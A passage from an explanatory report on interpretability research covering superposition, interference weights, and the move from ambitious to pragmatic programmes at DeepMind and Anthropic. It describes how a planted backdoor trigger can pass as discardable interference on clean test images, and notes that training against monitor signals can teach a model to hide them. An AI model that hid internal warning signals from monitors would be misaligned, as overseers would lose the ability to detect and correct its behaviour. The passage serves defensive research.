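A more recent dispute is about how orderly the unexplained part is. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts seems to respond to a V-shaped outline that both share. The car signal does spread into dog neurons, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses their combination to recover it. If he is right, neither of the *Zoom In* examples at the start of this report shows superposition.

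Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture. He judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer to be easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. This result doesn't explain the original network, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and said it defined a single meaning too loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that neurons which make sense individually could behave unexpectedly in combination. A count of readable neurons doesn't address this concern. The count also depends on whether weak activations are included, since Cammarata finds that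 they tend to add related meanings.

Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore one part of the residual, the interference weights, when the goal is *alignment* (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend). They argue that interference is essentially noise, which doesn't help the model and which training would remove if the model had enough room. They say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny", and that it may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole network at once.

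Interference left out of an explanation still affects the output. If it helps to cause adversarial examples, an attacker could exploit the omitted connections. Olah and colleagues allow for this by proposing to separate interference weights from the rest, so that researchers can include them when they matter.

A planted trigger makes it harder to separate interference from useful weights. Under one definition, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss, but the loss depends on the images. The trigger's weights are useful on the attacker's training data but may look useless on clean test images, so a researcher could discard them as interference. In the backdoor experiment, deleting the trigger direction lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet, so there might be little sign of the trigger in tests on clean images.

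### What are explanations for?

People can agree on how closely an explanation matches a model and still disagree about whether it is good enough, because they need it for different purposes. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) discusses a finding by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations in a language model raises its loss by only 2.9%. The author praises the work but recalls that interpretability was partly meant to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A small average increase in loss is good evidence that an approximation captures a model's usual behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it captures rare behaviour.

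In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse language models described earlier, defends trying to understand networks fully. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when a new system will break it.

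Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing method scores zero on the strongest available tests. Gao sees this as leaving the field plenty of room to measure progress. One of the proposed tests replaces activations with values predicted from an explanation. Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test on ResNet-50 and also got scores close to zero.

In the best reply, a commenter on Gao's essay argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The residual poses the same problem. The commenter had once hoped that informal arguments would be enough, but self-repair makes them difficult in practice. If researchers settle for informal arguments, it isn't clear how the ambitious programme differs from a pragmatic one.

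Another commenter defended Gao for a different reason. Many practical safety methods find a warning signal and then train or select models to reduce it, which can teach a model to hide the signal. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and could point to the cause.

The largest teams have been moving away from seeking complete explanations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. Its team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

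Lindsey's reasons come from language models. These models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need monitors that read activations directly. Some models have also behaved badly in real use, and someone has to find out why. An incomplete explanation can often be enough to debug a known error like this. Monitoring is more demanding because a monitor also has to catch new kinds of behaviour.

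Gao objects to Lindsey's approach because a tool that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. But the approach can solve problems now, while no complete account exists of even a mid-sized classifier. Karayalçin and colleagues removed most of their backdoors with an average and a subtraction, without tracing any circuits, because they already knew what the trigger looked like.
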